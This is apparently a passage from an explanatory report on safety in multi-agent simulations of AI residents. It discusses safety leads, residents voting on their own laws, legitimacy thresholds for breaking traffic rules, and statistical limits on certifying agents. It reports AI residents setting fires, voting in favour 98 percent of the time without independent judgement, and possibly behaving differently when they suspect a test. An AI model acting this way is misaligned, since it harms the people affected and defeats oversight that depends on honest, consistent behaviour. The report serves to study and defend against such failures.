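The safety lead was one of the programmers, who was responsible for the whole system and could change anyone's code. Most of the lead's benefit disappears in the last column, so that benefit seems to have come from having someone who checked. The document probably worked by making each programmer more cautious instead. The improvement from group chat was too uncertain to rely on, and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

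The explanation is less certain than the effect of the lead. A language model with access to each run's outcome judged from the transcripts whether agents had noticed harm. On the news task, the same three behaviours helped explain the gap for only one of the five models, all of which were versions of Claude.

The members of a work team share a goal, get their tasks from a manager, and produce one piece of software that someone can test. Emergence World's residents instead compete for credits, and no one is responsible for the town as a whole. Diffusion of responsibility could still occur there, for example if ten residents see a fire and each leaves filing a complaint to someone else. But that doesn't explain why Flora started the fires.

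Giving a resident a title alone probably wouldn't keep the others within the rules. All five towns had a resident named Lovely, whose role description made her the city's conscience, and the Grok town still collapsed. The safety lead had a title but could also repair other agents' work. The nearest equivalent in a town would be a constable who could suspend a resident's tools for a day, though a constable like Flora might use that power against her rivals. Researchers could rerun the Gemini town with no constable, with one who has only the title, and with one who can suspend tools, and compare the number of crimes.

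### Laws that residents pass themselves

Residents can also make their own rules, but voting is a useful safeguard only if some voters notice problems that others miss. Emergence World's prompt tells residents to weigh each proposal and not to vote for everything, and the constitution requires independent judgement. The Claude residents still voted in favour 98 percent of the time, although some objections may be missing because voting ended early.

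Ten copies of one model may also share blind spots. Suppose each of the nine residents other than the proposer has a 70 percent chance of spotting a harmful proposal, and four votes against are enough to block it. They would block it about 97 percent of the time if they judged independently, but only 70 percent of the time if they always reached the same judgment. A town that mixes models should have more independent voters, but the one that Akkil and colleagues ran had trouble agreeing on anything.

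Many of the laws were also only text. The prompt refers residents to the town hall for the full constitution, so a resident who doesn't go there may never read a new article. A law has a more direct effect when the administrator changes the software, for instance by removing a resident. The mixed town used this power to expel Mira and Flora, but Flora was still setting fires on day 12 of 15, so her expulsion came late. Smaller penalties might work sooner, since news of another company's fine made the purchasing agents in Okamoto, Erol and Erol's test much more law-abiding.

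### When breaking a rule is right

Strict enforcement can cause harm in situations the designers didn't foresee. A gate that never let residents cross at a red light would trap them near a burning building. *PAVE*, the study of traffic rules in a modified Smallville, was mainly an attempt to give residents better judgement about exceptions.

Yehia and colleagues divide the decision whether to break a rule into four stages. The model describes the scene, scores it, decides whether to break the rule, and, if so, plans the smallest violation needed. The most important score is legitimacy, from 1 to 100. It is high only if obeying would cause real harm, the violation is no larger than necessary, and no lawful alternative would work. Each resident has a legitimacy threshold based on its personality, and must obey the rule if the score is below it.

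Carlos, a careful scientist, has a threshold of 65. While he chats in a café, the legitimacy score for breaking a traffic rule is 8. When a fire comes within two map squares of him, the score rises to 91, and he escapes against the traffic signal. Once he is 15 squares away, the score falls to 42, and he obeys the rules again.

In the fire tests on GPT-4o, residents with this design broke traffic rules to escape in 81 percent of their decisions. Residents with the ordinary Smallville design did so in 12 percent, and some queued at a red light while the café burned. Smallville's importance scale helps explain this, because its top examples are big personal events rather than dangers. The model rated the importance of a nearby fire at only about 29 out of 100. The new design also prevented most unjustified violations.

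| Behaviour | Full design | Without the threshold | Ordinary Smallville design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke rules unrelated to the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Obeyed a traffic officer | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Followed jaywalkers when late | 4% | 39% | 58% |

These differences are large, but the test cases closely resembled examples in the instructions. The prompt for scoring legitimacy gives a fire two squares away a score of 92 and lateness a score of 12, and residents then faced a fire and a late appointment. The results show that clear guidance about exceptions works in the cases it describes, but they provide much less evidence about how residents would handle a case that nobody had described.

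The "hard gate" in Yehia and colleagues' system is a threshold that the prompt instructs the model to obey. Ordinary code could instead compare the two numbers and enforce the result. But the legitimacy score would still come from a model, so a resident who believed a false report of a fire could get permission to break the rule. For real agents, a gate that allows a short list of emergency actions and immediately notifies a person might be safer.

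### Approving an agent for real use

Akkil and colleagues argue that certifying a model on its own is incomplete, and that developers should test it among a realistic mix of other agents. A town can provide that mix for weeks at a time. A company can also run the same agent there with prompt rules alone, then with gates, then with a safety lead, and stage attacks like the phishing messages in Emergence World's second run.

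A clean record in such a test doesn't rule out frequent violations in a larger deployment. If an agent commits no violations in *n* independent actions, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. For the Claude town, with an estimated 18,000 actions, that limit is one violation in 6,000. A company with 1,000 agents, each as active as Kade was there, would see about 122,000 actions a day and, at that limit, about 20 violations.

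Actions within a town aren't independent, because a single quarrel can affect hundreds of them, so it is safer to count whole runs. Five runs without a serious incident are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 45 percent per run. Lowering that limit to 5 percent takes 59 clean runs.

A model that treats the town as a story, or suspects a test, may behave quite differently with a customer's files, where the stakes are real. The rate of arson in a town therefore can't be converted into a rate of sabotage at work, even with more runs.

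A company can narrow the gap between the town and the agent's job by giving residents its real payment, email and file tools, with the same permissions and gates but invented customers and money. Temptations would come from the work, such as a target that the agent can meet only by skipping an approval. If the agent pays a forged invoice, the company can put a gate on payments and run the test again. If the agent refuses, the company has learned how it handles that kind of forgery, though the agent may have suspected that the money wasn't real.
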